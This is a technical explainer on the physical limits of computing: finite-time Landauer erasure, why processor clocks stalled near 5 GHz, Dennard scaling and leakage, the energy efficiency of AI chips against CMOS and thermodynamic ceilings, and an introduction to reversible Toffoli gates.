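Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least work W that erasure in a time τ requires if the experimenter can give the wells any shape at any moment:

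ln 2 + Var(x)/2Dτ ≤ W/k_B T ≤ ln 2 + 2Var(x)/Dτ.

Here D measures how quickly the particle diffuses, and Var(x) is the variance of its position, which is roughly the square of half the distance between the wells.

The upper and lower bounds on the extra work differ by a factor of four. In a slow erasure, the particle moves all the way to the middle of the other well. The method that takes the least work in a very fast erasure is to push the particle just past the boundary and let it settle later. This halves the distance and so cuts the friction loss to a quarter.

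Early experiments released more extra heat than necessary. For Bérut's bead, the extra heat was about 8 k_B T divided by the duration in seconds, so a 10-second erasure released about 1.5 k_B T in total. Proesmans and colleagues calculate that this excess was 5.7 times the minimum possible for slow erasure, and that the excess in Jun and colleagues' experiment was 3.1 times the minimum. A practical bit can be erased faster than a bead in water. If D stays the same, shortening the distance by a factor of 100 allows erasure 10,000 times faster for the same extra heat.

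These formulas apply when friction is so heavy that motion stops as soon as the force does. A cantilever in air keeps swinging and takes about two milliseconds to lose its excess energy. Barros and colleagues found that slower erasures again needed extra energy proportional to 1/τ. Faster ones did not follow this pattern because the heat had no time to escape. In the ideal fast case, squeezing two states into one doubles the effective temperature of the cantilever's motion, which raises the minimum from 0.69 to 1 k_B T, before counting losses to friction.

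At these speeds, a simple erasure procedure often left the bit with the wrong value. Barros and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on a simulation of the cantilever to find better ways of moving the wells. For an erasure lasting one vibration (about 0.9 milliseconds), the network's procedure needed a quarter of the work. It failed in between 0.1% and 1% of fast erasures, which is good for the experiment but much too high for a computer.

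### Why cooling does not avoid the limit

The limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can release less heat when it erases bits. But a refrigerator has to move that heat somewhere warmer, which takes work.

Cooling a computer below room temperature does not reduce the minimum heat that erasing a bit releases into the room, even with a perfect refrigerator. If the computer is at temperature T_c and the room at T_h, each erasure releases at least k_B T_c ln 2 of heat, and with it at least k_B ln 2 of entropy. The refrigerator cannot destroy this entropy, so it must deliver at least as much to the room. This requires at least k_B T_h ln 2 of heat, the same minimum as for a computer at room temperature.

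At 1 kelvin the limit is 300 times lower than at 300 kelvin, but a perfect refrigerator would use 299 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 1 kelvin to room temperature. Gaudenzi and colleagues measured 1.18 × 10^-23 joules of heat per erasure in molecules at 1 kelvin. With the work of refrigeration included, the total would be at least 3.5 × 10^-21 joules, slightly above the room-temperature limit. Cooling can still save energy in other ways, for example by reducing the resistance of wires.

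The minimum heat of erasing a bit depends on the temperature of the place where the heat finally ends up. In deep space, a computer could in principle radiate its heat into a background of 2.7 kelvin, and the minimum would be about 110 times lower than on Earth.

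## Why processor clocks stopped near 5 gigahertz

At 5 gigahertz, each clock cycle lasts 200 picoseconds. Clock rates stopped rising near there because each cycle has to leave time for a whole chain of gates, and heat kept engineers from making those gates much faster. The quantum speed limit does not explain the stop, since it would let a switch with today's switching energy change state in about two millionths of a picosecond.

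### From one transistor to one clock cycle

Each gate in the chain has to charge or discharge its output wire before the next gate can respond. Bringing a capacitance C to a voltage V takes a charge of CV, so a current I needs a time

t = CV/I.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Nanoelectronics* gives the inverse, I/CV, as the highest frequency at which the gate can switch.

Suppose a transistor delivers 0.1 milliamperes at one volt. It can charge a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads, about that of one small transistor, in one picosecond. In a real circuit, the transistor must also charge the output wire and the inputs of several other gates. If these bring the total to 0.8 femtofarads, the gate takes 8 picoseconds, and a chain of 20 such gates takes 160 picoseconds.

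Designers then add a safety margin. The storage circuit at the end of the chain needs a steady input for a moment before it can capture the bit, and the clock signal does not reach every part of the chip at exactly the same time. Some transistors leave the factory slower than others, and the supply voltage sags when many gates switch together. Allowing 40 picoseconds for all of this brings the cycle to 200 picoseconds, so the processor runs at 5 gigahertz even though a single transistor could switch a trillion times per second.

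Terahertz ratings for transistors can also be misleading because they usually refer to the highest frequency at which the transistor can still amplify a weak signal, whereas a logic gate has to move its output all the way between 0 and 1.

To compare processors built with different transistors, engineers measure the clock cycle in gate delays. The standard unit is the time an inverter (a NOT gate) takes to drive four copies of itself. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a cycle lasted 60 to 90 of these delays at the end of the 1980s but only 12 to 25 in 2003 and 2004. Designers shortened the cycle largely by pipelining, which divides the work on each instruction into shorter stages and handles one stage per cycle, as on an assembly line. As a result, clock rates were about four times as high as faster transistors alone would have made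 them.

Pipelining has diminishing returns because every stage needs its own storage and safety margin. By 2011, the number of gate delays per cycle had begun to rise again.

### The power that switching takes

Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V draws an energy of CV² from the supply. Half of it turns into heat as the current flows through the transistor, and the other half does so when the gate later discharges the wire. The switching power of a whole chip is therefore

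P = aCV²f,

where C is the total capacitance, f is the clock frequency and a, the activity, is the fraction of the capacitance that the chip charges and discharges in each cycle.

A billion of the gates in the example above, with a tenth of them charging and discharging in each cycle, would use 400 watts at 5 gigahertz. Voltage matters most because power is proportional to its square. Lowering the voltage reduces power but also slows the gates, because a transistor's current falls faster than the charge it has to deliver.

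### Dennard scaling

For about three decades, chipmakers could raise the clock rate without raising the heat per unit area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues showed that this is possible if a transistor's voltage and all its dimensions shrink by the same factor, which has typically been 1.4 per generation.

Shrinking lengths and widths by a factor of 1.4 halves a gate's area, so twice as many gates fit on the chip. Capacitance, voltage and current each fall by the same factor, so the delay CV/I does too. The switching energy CV² falls by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. Each gate switches 1.4 times as often with 1/2.7 of the energy, so it uses half the power, and twice as many gates give off the same total heat as before.

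After three generations of shrinking, a chip of the same size would have eight times as many gates and run 2.7 times as fast on the same power. This assumes that the voltage falls with each generation.

| Change after one shrink by 1.4 | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gates per area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | × 0.36 | × 0.71 |
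| Power per gate | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Heat per area | × 1 | × 2 |

Real processors became hotter even while Dennard's rules held for their transistors. Supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s to keep chips compatible with the rest of the system. Pipelining then raised clock rates faster than the rules assumed, and more layers of wiring added capacitance. In a National Research Council comparison that removes the effect of better transistors, Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the earlier i486 but used 23 times as much power.

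### Leakage and the 60-millivolt rule

Dennard scaling failed because transistors do not switch off completely. A transistor controls current with an energy barrier, and the voltage on its gate raises or lowers that barrier. The threshold voltage is roughly the gate voltage needed to lower the barrier enough for the transistor to conduct well. When the transistor is off, a few electrons still have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier, and they make up the leakage current.

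The share of electrons with enough energy to cross the barrier falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, each time the barrier rises by k_B T. At room temperature, k_B T divided by the charge of one electron is about 26 millivolts. A tenfold change takes ln 10, or about 2.3, times that voltage, so lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts multiplies the leakage by ten.

This is the ideal case. The gate terminal controls the barrier imperfectly in the transistors that the National Research Council describes, so the same change takes about 1.3 times the voltage. A working chip also runs above room temperature. At 100 °C, the two effects together raise the figure to 96 millivolts, close to the council's rule of thumb of 100 millivolts.

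Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, which made leakage negligible. By the council's figures, a billion transistors that are each a tenth of a micrometre wide and all switched off would leak a total of roughly a millionth of an ampere with a threshold of 800 millivolts, a tenth of an ampere with 300 millivolts and 10 amperes with 100 millivolts.

Chipmakers could not keep lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold voltage, because the current through a transistor that is on depends roughly on the difference between the two, and the gates would have slowed down. Instead, they accepted some leakage and largely stopped lowering either voltage. Total power is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power. According to the council, leakage began to constrain designs at roughly the 130-nanometre generation and noticeably affected total chip power by the 90-nanometre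 generation.

According to Markov, Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because its heat per unit area would have required awkward cooling. The industry had expected processors of the 45-nanometre generation to run at 10 gigahertz, but they reached 3 to 4. Clock speeds stopped growing in about 2005, when power per chip passed 100 watts, according to lecture slides from Imperial College London's *Advanced Computer Architecture*. The National Research Council put the most heat that air cooling could remove from a processor at about 130 watts.

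Manufacturers began putting several slower processor cores on one chip instead. If the 400-watt example runs at half the frequency and can then work at 0.8 volts, its power falls to 128 watts. Two copies do as much work as the original for 256 watts, provided the software can divide the work between them. GPUs such as the H100, which have many multipliers and a slower clock, benefit in the same way.

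The 60-millivolt rule applies to any switch in which electrons cross a thermal barrier, so changing the material would not remove it. In *Transmission engineering as a route to subthermal switching*, Ghosh (2015) explains that the voltage a switch needs depends on the required ratio between its on and off currents and on how steeply the current responds to voltage. Under the 60-millivolt rule, a ratio of 10,000 takes at least 240 millivolts.

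A tunnelling transistor can respond more steeply because its electrons pass through the barrier instead of over it. The Imperial College slides quote a report that a Californian team built one in 2015 that worked at 0.1 volts. But such transistors switched too slowly for fast chips because they tend to carry too little current to charge a wire quickly. Tiny mechanical relays could also work at low voltages, but the National Research Council expected them to take around a nanosecond to move, or five cycles at 5 gigahertz.

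### The smallest switch that moves charge

*Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues, 2003) estimates how far any switch of this general kind could improve. It reduces the transistor to one electron and two wells separated by a barrier. The electron's position stores the bit, and the bit counts as lost when the electron has a 50% chance of crossing the barrier by itself.

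Thermal motion alone gives a 50% chance when the barrier is k_B T ln 2 high, the same energy as the Landauer limit. From this energy E and the uncertainty principle, the model derives a minimum size and switching time:

x = ħ/√(2mE) ≈ 1.5 nanometres

t = ħ/E ≈ 0.04 picoseconds,

where m is the mass of the electron. The Margolus-Levitin bound gives a slightly longer time, 0.06 picoseconds, for the same energy.

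A single layer of switches this size, packed side by side, would contain 4.7 × 10^13 switches per square centimetre. Kumar (2015) calculates in *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* that if each switch gave off E every 0.04 picoseconds, the layer would produce 3.7 megawatts per square centimetre. This is about 600 times the heat given off by the same area of the Sun's surface.

Even this figure is too low, because the electron would also tunnel through a barrier 1.5 nanometres wide and k_B T ln 2 high with a probability of about 13%. With a higher barrier to compensate, Zhirnov and colleagues calculate 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimetre. A higher energy makes the model's switches smaller and faster, so heat per area rises with the cube of the energy.

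Craig Lent of the University of Notre Dame disputed whether these limits were fundamental. He argued that a steeper barrier could confine an electron in less space, and noted that chemists had already made molecular switches smaller than 1.5 nanometres that worked at room temperature. He also argued that a switch need not give off the energy of its barrier, because a machine can lower the barrier before moving the electron and recover most of the energy.

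Zhirnov and Cavin (2007), in *Comment on 'Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata'*, replied that changing a barrier means charging a capacitor, and that current through any real resistance loses energy. Lent compared this loss to friction in an engine, which no designer can eliminate but has no fixed minimum. Jun and colleagues' control experiment supports Lent on heat, though only for slow operation. The model is best read as an estimate for switches that discard their energy at every step, as ordinary CMOS does.

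### Which limit is reached first

In 2003, Zhirnov and colleagues cited 790 watts per square centimetre as the best experimental cooling, achieved with water in fine channels cut into the silicon, and put the maximum at about 1,000. Later devices have exceeded that maximum. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, removed more than 2,000 watts per square centimetre with water in 2026, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Energy efficient liquid cooling for advanced semiconductor packaging*. In 2025, Peking University announced that it had removed 3,000 with water jets and channels embedded in the chip, using only 0.9 watts per square centimetre for pumping.

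A processor might not be able to use all of that capacity. At 1,000 watts per square centimetre, the Peking device warmed by at most 65 kelvin, according to Electronics For You's *Three layer microfluidic device cools small electronics*. Silicon circuits can run at up to about 400 kelvin, 100 kelvin above room temperature. Heat flow is roughly proportional to the temperature difference, so the same flow of water could remove about 1,500 watts per square centimetre from a processor.

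Even 3,000 watts is only about 1/1,200 of the power the model's fully packed layer would need at full speed. To stay within 3,000 watts, each switch would have to wait about 45 picoseconds between operations, which limits the layer to 22 gigahertz. These switches would also be useless, because they lose their bits half the time. Reliable bits need a barrier of 46 k_B T, which takes 66 times the energy. At the same density and power, that would reduce the rate to about 0.3 gigahertz if every switch operated in every cycle.

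Heat therefore limits a dense layer of charge-based switches long before their minimum switching time does. Designers can avoid the worst of the heat by spreading the switches out, leaving most of them idle in any cycle, or running them slowly. Zhirnov and colleagues concluded that designers would have to trade density against speed, which had improved together for decades. Markov cites an extreme forecast from the early 2010s that 99% of a chip would soon have to stay switched off at any given time, a condition known as dark silicon.

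Current chips produce far less heat per square centimetre than the best laboratory cooling can remove. The H100's main die covers about 8 square centimetres, so even if all of the H100's 700 watts came from it, the average would be less than 90 watts per square centimetre. For such chips, the prices of electricity and cooling equipment matter as well as the maximum rate of heat removal.

### Today's clocks and the overclocking record

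Intel's Core i9-13900KS was the first processor sold with a clock rate of 6.0 gigahertz, according to SkatterBencher (2024), a site about overclocking (running a chip faster than its maker specifies). The processor reaches this peak rate only when its temperature and power use are within limits.

A Chinese overclocker known as wytiwx set the overclocking record of 9.206 gigahertz in May 2026 with a Core i9-14900KF, according to heise online's *Record clock speed*. He cooled the chip with liquid helium, which boils at −269 °C. Only one core had to reach that speed, and only briefly. Overclockers choose such a chip from dozens or even hundreds of samples.

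Cooling alone can speed up an existing design only modestly. Colder transistors leak less and colder wires have less resistance, so the chip can tolerate a higher voltage, but the signal still has to pass through the same chain of gates. Liquid helium raised the clock rate only about 50% above the fastest rate at which Intel sold the 13900KS. An AMD processor held the record at about 8.8 gigahertz for a decade, and Intel chips have since improved on it by less than 5%.

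### Faster devices in the laboratory

Some laboratory devices switch far faster than the gates in a processor, but a processor needs billions of devices that can drive one another. *What constitutes a nanoswitch?* (2014) stresses that gain makes this possible in CMOS. A gate with gain restores a weakened input to full strength, so engineers can connect gates into complex circuits without separate amplifiers.

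The fastest conventional transistors are made of indium phosphide, in which electrons move more easily than in silicon. In 2014 engineers at Northrop Grumman demonstrated a ten-stage indium phosphide amplifier at one terahertz. The circuit amplified a signal but performed no logic.

Superconducting logic represents bits as very short voltage pulses and works at a few kelvin. In 1999, a circuit of this kind that halves the frequency of its input ran at up to 770 gigahertz, though it was tiny and had no long chain of gates to wait for. *Attojoule Superconducting Thermal Logic and Memories* (Wang, Noordzij and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a different superconducting switch that turns on and off within picoseconds and uses energies on the scale of 10^-18 joules. The paper presents it as a building block for electronics that has to be cold anyway, such as the control circuits of quantum computers.

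Switches driven by light are faster still. In 2022 physicists in Germany and the United States used pairs of femtosecond laser pulses as the inputs to a logic gate made of graphene and gold. In 2025 a group at the University of Arizona reported switching the current in a graphene transistor in less than a femtosecond. Each was a single device that took laser pulses as input and produced a small electric current, which could not drive a second gate of the same kind.

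A magnetic memory device from the University of Tokyo is closer to ordinary electronics. Tom's Hardware's *Laser driven spintronic memory device switches 1,000 times faster than DRAM* reports that it changed state in 40 picoseconds and kept its bit without power. Electrical pulses could switch it, including those a laser produced in a light detector. This too was a single device, and it is fast only for a memory, since several logic gates can switch in sequence in 40 picoseconds, a fifth of a clock cycle at 5 gigahertz.

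## Energy per operation in AI chips, and how far it can fall

At fixed power, a data centre's speed depends on how many operations it performs per joule. If a Rubin GPU performs 15 trillion four-bit FLOP per joule, 100 megawatts of Rubin GPUs can perform at most 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP per second.

### What today's chips achieve

A chip's FLOP per joule is its dense rate divided by its power. The table uses NVIDIA's 700 watts for the H100 and three power figures for Rubin: the 1.8 kilowatts NVIDIA assumed for a four-GPU system in a June 2026 datasheet, an unofficial 2.3 kilowatts from Tom's Hardware, and each GPU's 3.15-kilowatt share of a full rack's power.

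| Chip and power | FP16 (trillion FLOP per joule) | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 700 W | 1.4 | 2.9 | none |
| Rubin, 1.8 kW | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19 |
| Rubin, 2.3 kW | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Rubin, 3.15 kW (share of rack) | 1.3 | 5.6 | 11 |

The comparisons below use 2.3 kilowatts for Rubin. If the true figure is 1.8 kilowatts, Rubin is about 28% more efficient than they show, a small difference compared with gaps of a hundredfold or more.

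These are peak rates for the chip alone. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists the B300, a GPU from the generation before Rubin, at 1.2 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts with its share of the surrounding equipment. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for about 40% of AI data centres' power use, so a typical site uses about 2.5 joules for every joule that reaches a GPU.

Rubin performs 15 trillion FP4 operations per joule, so each operation uses 0.066 picojoules, about 23 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. That ratio exaggerates the room for improvement, because a single operation switches many transistors and charges the wires between them.

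### A model of the limit for CMOS

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how many FLOP per joule CMOS could ever reach. It assumes four-bit arithmetic at about 300 kelvin, on a digital chip that stores bits as electric charge, loses that charge's energy at each switch, and keeps memory separate from logic. The model excludes optical links, analog circuits, carbon nanotubes and reversible logic.

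Earlier estimates often gave a single number without a margin of error. One from 2005 put the maximum for the technology of the time at about 10 billion 64-bit FLOP per joule. The H100 reaches about 96 billion, going by NVIDIA's rate of 67 trillion per second, but without an error range it is hard to say whether the estimate was wrong or the technology had changed. Ho and colleagues therefore gave a range for every quantity in their formula:

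energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × wires × voltage²).

| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
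| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

#### The energy of switching

The range for energy per switch comes from earlier studies of how much energy a reliable switch needs. The paper also gives the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is roughly k_B T. The correct value is k_B T ln 2, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, but the error does not affect the range.

The most efficient end of the range, about 7 k_B T, looks too low for ordinary logic, because thermal motion would flip a bit over a barrier of that height about once in every 1,400 attempts. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, 1.7 × 10^-19 joules or 42 k_B T, is more plausible because it is close to the 46 k_B T needed for an error probability of 10^-20.

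To count the switches, Ho and colleagues started from a published circuit that multiplies two four-bit integers. It has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders (which add three bits) and 4 half adders (which add two), for a total of 368 transistors. They rounded this down to 300 to allow for a tighter design. In practice, only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a given cycle, so their minimum is 30 switches per FLOP.

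A real chip also needs transistors to control the arithmetic and deliver its data. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it completes per cycle. Even if only a third of them are used for FP16 arithmetic, that third is about ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. The upper end of the range, 3,000 switches, assumes the same tenfold overhead and that every transistor switches.

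With these ranges, switching alone would allow between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per joule.

#### The energy of wires

Wires use a growing share of a chip's energy. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, but a millimetre of wire has about the same capacitance as before, and chips contain more wire. A 2004 study cited by Ho and colleagues found that wires already accounted for about half of the power used in switching.

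The capacitance of on-chip wires has stayed at about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre since at least 2007. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulation between the wires could reduce the capacitance by at most a factor of four, because silicon dioxide, the usual insulator, gives the wires only about four times the capacitance they would have in empty space. The tenfold reduction at the efficient end of the range is therefore optimistic.

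Ho and colleagues estimated the average wire length per transistor from the H100. If charging wires took all of the chip's 700 watts, and a tenth of its transistors switched in each cycle, each transistor would have about 240 nanometres of wire. This is five times the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates, which is 48 nanometres in a leading manufacturing process. They assumed this ratio would persist. In the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast, the spacing shrinks only to 38 nanometres by 2037, which gives the upper end of their range, 190 nanometres. For the lower end, they assumed a spacing of 2.5 nanometres.

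Because these wires run mostly within the arithmetic units, the model largely leaves out the energy of fetching numbers from external memory, which can exceed the energy of the arithmetic. A complete computer would be less efficient than the model's best-case estimate.

Voltage has the largest effect after the number of wires, because the energy depends on the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory, a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but under the 60-millivolt rule it would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues judged that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy saving, and set the minimum at 0.1 volts.

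Multiplying the most efficient values gives 7.5 × 10^-20 joules per FLOP for the wires, or 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. The paper's table gives 1.3 × 10^18, apparently a misprint, since the paper's discussion of leakage uses 10^19. The least efficient values give 2.4 × 10^13, but the table gives 1.5 × 10^13. Neither error should affect the final estimate, which comes from the ranges of the individual quantities.

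#### Why the model leaves out leakage

Ho and colleagues treated leakage as negligible. Chipmakers have adopted FinFETs, transistors whose channel is a raised fin with the gate wrapped around it, which gives the gate much better control over the current than in older designs. One measurement of FinFET leakage implies that a chip with 80 billion of them would waste about a hundredth of a watt. The same number of older transistors, each leaking 10 billionths of an ampere, would waste 520 watts.

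This is harder to defend at 0.1 or 0.2 volts, where a fast transistor would need a low threshold voltage and would leak far more. In a study of a 16-bit multiplier, total energy was lowest at about 0.2 volts, because below that leakage outweighed the saving from lowering the voltage further. Ho and colleagues accept that their argument requires a sufficiently high voltage, and they list low-voltage leakage among the things a better model should include.

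### The central estimate and its spread

Ho and colleagues combined the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each quantity, calculates the result and repeats this many times. They sampled each quantity on a logarithmic scale, so the number of switches, for example, was as likely to fall between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000.

Ho and colleagues also allowed for unknown links between the quantities. Shorter wires, for example, might have a higher capacitance per metre. In each draw, the simulation chose the strength and sign of the correlations at random. They call this method crude, but preferred it to assuming independence, which would have made the result look too certain.

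The geometric mean of the results (the average on a logarithmic scale) was 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 FLOP per joule. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction, so about two thirds of the results should lie between roughly 10^15 and 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP per joule.

A hand calculation with every quantity at the logarithmic midpoint of its range gives a similar result, 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Switching takes 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP and the wires take 5.5 × 10^-17. The simulated average is about half the hand-calculated result because an unusually high value for either term raises the total energy more than an unusually low value reduces it.

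The middle values imply large hardware improvements. The voltage would have to fall from 0.7 to about 0.25 volts, although chipmakers largely stopped lowering it in the 2000s, and wire capacitance would have to fall by two thirds. With the roadmap's 0.6 volts, 190-nanometre wires and no reduction in capacitance, the formula gives only 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP per joule for 300 wires, about 16 times Rubin's efficiency.

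### How far current chips are from the estimate

Ho and colleagues wanted to compare their estimate with the H100, which has no FP4 mode, so they assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. An FP16 operation then takes 16 times as much energy as an FP4 operation, and the limit at 16 bits would be 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, or 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. They estimated a 50% chance that improvement would end before that point.

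In newer chips, efficiency rises less steeply than the square rule predicts as precision falls. Rubin performs 8.75 times as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP16, and the B300 performs 6 times as many. These ratios of speed equal the ratios of energy efficiency only if each chip draws the same power at both precisions.

The rule describes the multiplier circuit better than the whole chip. Moving a 4-bit number takes about a quarter of the energy of moving a 16-bit one, not a sixteenth, and some control circuits do the same work at any precision. Designers also choose how much of the chip to give each format, so the ratio partly reflects what customers want.

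A direct comparison at four bits does not need the rule. At 2.3 kilowatts, Rubin performs 1.5 × 10^13 FP4 FLOP per joule, and the central estimate is about 310 times that. The ratio ranges from 240 if Rubin draws 1.8 kilowatts to 420 if it draws 3.15 kilowatts.

Rubin's gap is larger than the H100's 207-fold gap, even though Rubin is four years newer, because the square rule equates the H100's FP16 efficiency with 2.3 × 10^13 FP4 FLOP per joule, more than Rubin achieves. Converting the estimate with Rubin's own ratio of 8.75 instead would put the H100 about 380-fold below the limit, so by a consistent measure chips have moved closer to the limit.

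### How many years of progress remain

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has risen by 40% a year, doubling about every two years, according to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI still gave roughly that rate in 2026. At 40% a year, a 207-fold improvement would take 16 years and a 310-fold one 17, so Rubin's successors would reach the central estimate in about 2043. The factor-of-five uncertainty moves this date by about five years either way.

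The date also depends on the assumed rate of improvement. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that the energy efficiency of GPUs used in machine learning doubled every three years. At that rate, the 310-fold improvement would take 25 years. If the roadmap's voltage and wire lengths are the practical limit, the remaining 16-fold improvement would take only eight years at 40% a year.

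Much of the recent progress in energy efficiency came from lower precision. Between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, efficiency at the lowest precision each chip supports (FP8 and then FP4) grew by about 52% a year. It grew by about 28% a year at a constant FP8 and by only 5% at FP16. Chipmakers can halve a four-bit format only twice before it reaches a single bit.

The estimate is for FP4, so the rate at which FP4 efficiency improves is the best guide to the years remaining. Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, performs 10 quadrillion dense FP4 FLOP per second at 1.2 kilowatts, or 8.3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Rubin, roughly two years later, is 1.8 times as efficient, a gain of about 35% per year. At that rate the gap would take 19 years to close, although two generations are too few to establish a trend.

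Energy was a small part of the cost of computing when Ho and colleagues wrote. An H100 sold for about $30,000, and running it at full power for five years would have cost about $3,000 at American industrial electricity prices. If chips become much cheaper but electricity does not, energy will set the minimum price of a FLOP.

Ho and colleagues calculate that humanity's annual energy use, about 5 × 10^20 joules, would still be enough for 10^35 FP16 FLOP at their central estimate. They put this at roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model.

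### A higher ceiling without CMOS

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers what chips could do if they were not restricted to CMOS. It is a rough research note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note uses the 200-fold figure from Ho and colleagues for CMOS, and starts from the Landauer limit for any technology that erases bits.

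An eight-bit FLOP takes in two eight-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses about eight bits. Davidson and colleagues rounded this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At room temperature, a joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. They estimate that current chips achieve about 10^13 FLOP per joule, leaving 6.5 orders of magnitude for improvement.

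The published efficiency figure for current chips was somewhat high for eight-bit arithmetic. At the time, Blackwell performed 5 quadrillion dense FP8 FLOP per second at 1.2 kilowatts, or 4.2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Its FP4 efficiency was close to 10^13, but FP4 would also need fewer erasures. The gap is 6.9 orders of magnitude with Blackwell's FP8 figure and 6.6 with Rubin's 7.6 × 10^12, so the published 6.5 is a fair approximation.

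The estimate of 10 erasures is harder to justify. It counts only the information lost between the inputs and the final output, but ordinary gates also lose information at intermediate steps. The 16 AND gates in an FP8 multiplier lose a total of about 19 bits if their inputs are random and are discarded, not counting the adders. A circuit could get close to 10 erasures only by performing most of its intermediate steps reversibly.

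The calculation also leaves out the energy needed for reliability. If a circuit discards 46 k_B T with each bit, enough to keep thermal errors rare, the ceiling falls by a factor of 66 to about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per joule. That is 4.8 orders of magnitude above Rubin's FP8 efficiency.

Davidson and colleagues leave out the extra heat of erasing bits quickly and the energy for moving data, both of which would lower the limit further. Moving data accounts for about half of the energy in the middle case of the CMOS model. Their figure is best read as an upper limit for machines that erase bits, and no known design could approach it. They note that reversible computing could exceed it.

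### The brain's energy efficiency

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a hundredth of the power of one Rubin GPU. Estimates of its efficiency in FLOP per joule differ by several orders of magnitude. The brain does not perform floating-point arithmetic, so researchers have to decide which events to count, such as signals crossing the junctions between nerve cells, and how much arithmetic it would take to reproduce each one.

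| Assumed brain computation (FLOP per second) | FLOP per joule at 20 W | Relative to Rubin at FP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 1/30 |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 3.3 times |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 330 times |

If the brain performed the equivalent of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, it would be as efficient as Rubin. At 10^17 FLOP per second, its efficiency would slightly exceed the central estimate for CMOS.

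Davidson and colleagues assume that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP. Over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, this is 10^15 FLOP per second, the middle row of the table. At that rate, the brain would be 3.3 times as efficient as Rubin at FP4 and about 29 times as efficient as Rubin at FP16. FP4 may be the fairer comparison, since Ho and colleagues note that four bits is in line with existing estimates of the precision of the brain's operations.

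Even at 10^15 operations per second, the brain would use 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, about 7 million times the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit at body temperature.

A FLOP count also does not measure how much a system can learn or do with those operations. A chip could match the brain's FLOP per joule and still use much more energy to learn the same skill if its learning method needed many more operations.

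## Reversible computing

A reversible computer can undo every step, so it erases nothing and avoids the Landauer limit. An ordinary CMOS switch gives off about 35,000 times the Landauer limit. A circuit that keeps its inputs can recover part of that energy, which is a more immediate reason to build a reversible computer.

### Gates that keep their inputs

IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if every output could have come from only one input. An AND gate is not reversible, but a Toffoli gate is. A Toffoli gate takes three inputs, a, b and c, leaves a and b unchanged, and flips c only if a and b are both 1.

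| a, b, c before | a, b, c after |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

The Toffoli gate takes three bits, a, b and c, and flips c only when a and b are both 1. Its eight possible inputs give eight different outputs, so each output identifies its input. If c starts at 0, it ends as a AND b. If c starts at 1, it ends as a NAND b, and designers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates. A second Toffoli gate undoes the first, because it flips c back whenever the first one flipped it.

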